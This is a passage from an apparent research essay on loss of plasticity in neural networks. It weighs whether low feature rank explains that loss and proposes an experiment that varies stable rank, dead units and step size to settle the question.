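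FIRE was the best method tested on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet when networks trained on a tenth of the data before seeing all of it. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a method called DASH did better. Han and colleagues compared the networks' curvature, their distance from the old weights and how close each matrix was to the ideal, but not their feature rank.

Two details of the experiments suggest that rank is not the whole explanation. Parseval regularisation pushes weights towards the same ideal as FIRE, and does so throughout training, yet networks trained with it learned more slowly on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet than those trained with FIRE. In vision transformers, Han and colleagues apply FIRE only to the query and key matrices, which determine how much weight the model gives each part of an image when processing another. Applying it to the feed-forward layers brought no clear benefit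 and sometimes made performance worse. Sun and colleagues found the lowest effective rank in these same layers, though in a larger transformer. If low rank were the main obstacle to learning, one would expect treating those layers to help.

Performance can also fall when plasticity returns. Han and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture that included other web pages. Reinitialising the whole model between the two stages removed any damage to its weights but also erased what it had learned, so it performed worse than a model left alone. A fair test of rank must therefore measure the ability to learn separately from the value of existing knowledge.

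### An experiment that could decide the matter

A stronger test would compare copies of one trained network that differ only in the spectrum of their features. One way to build them is to add a linear layer with weights A between the last ReLU layer and the output layer, so that the features are hA, where h is the ReLU layer's activations. Each copy would have a different A, chosen to give stable ranks of, for example, 2, 20 and 200. Everything below A would be identical, including the dead units and the size of the weights. The A matrices would all have the same overall size, and the feature matrices would all have the same sum of squares. The test requires a starting network in which h has not lost its weak directions, because multiplying by A cannot restore them.

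Each copy would get a new output layer with all its weights at zero, so all the copies would start with the same predictions and error. They would then train on many new targets unrelated to the old task. One version of the test would train only the output layer, and the other would train all the layers.

How much faster the even copy learns depends on the step size. Suppose the squared singular values sum to 512 in two copies with 512 directions each. One copy has half the total in a single direction, and the other has the total spread evenly across all directions. With the same small step, the output layer learns along a typical direction about twice as fast in the even copy. If each copy instead uses the largest step that its strongest direction allows, the even copy is about 500 times faster. The experimenters should therefore report results both with a shared step size and with the best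 step size for each copy.

Experiments that raise the rank should measure curvature but not hold it fixed. If rank affects learning, it probably does so through the neural tangent kernel, so holding curvature constant could remove the effect being tested.

In a second set of copies, half of the last ReLU layer's 512 units would be dead. The other 256 still allow a stable rank of 2, 20 or 200, so the experimenters could vary rank and dead units independently.

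If low rank damages plasticity, the higher-rank copies should learn faster even when all the layers train. If low rank is compression that the earlier layers can undo, the higher-rank copies should have a clear advantage when only the output layer trains, but little or none when all the layers train. If dead units are the cause, copies with more of them should learn more slowly at every rank, while copies with the same number of dead units should learn about equally fast when all the layers train. If raising the rank from 2 to 20 helps but raising it from 20 to 200 does not, a network needs only a certain minimum rank, which is the weaker claim that Lyle and colleagues made in 2022.
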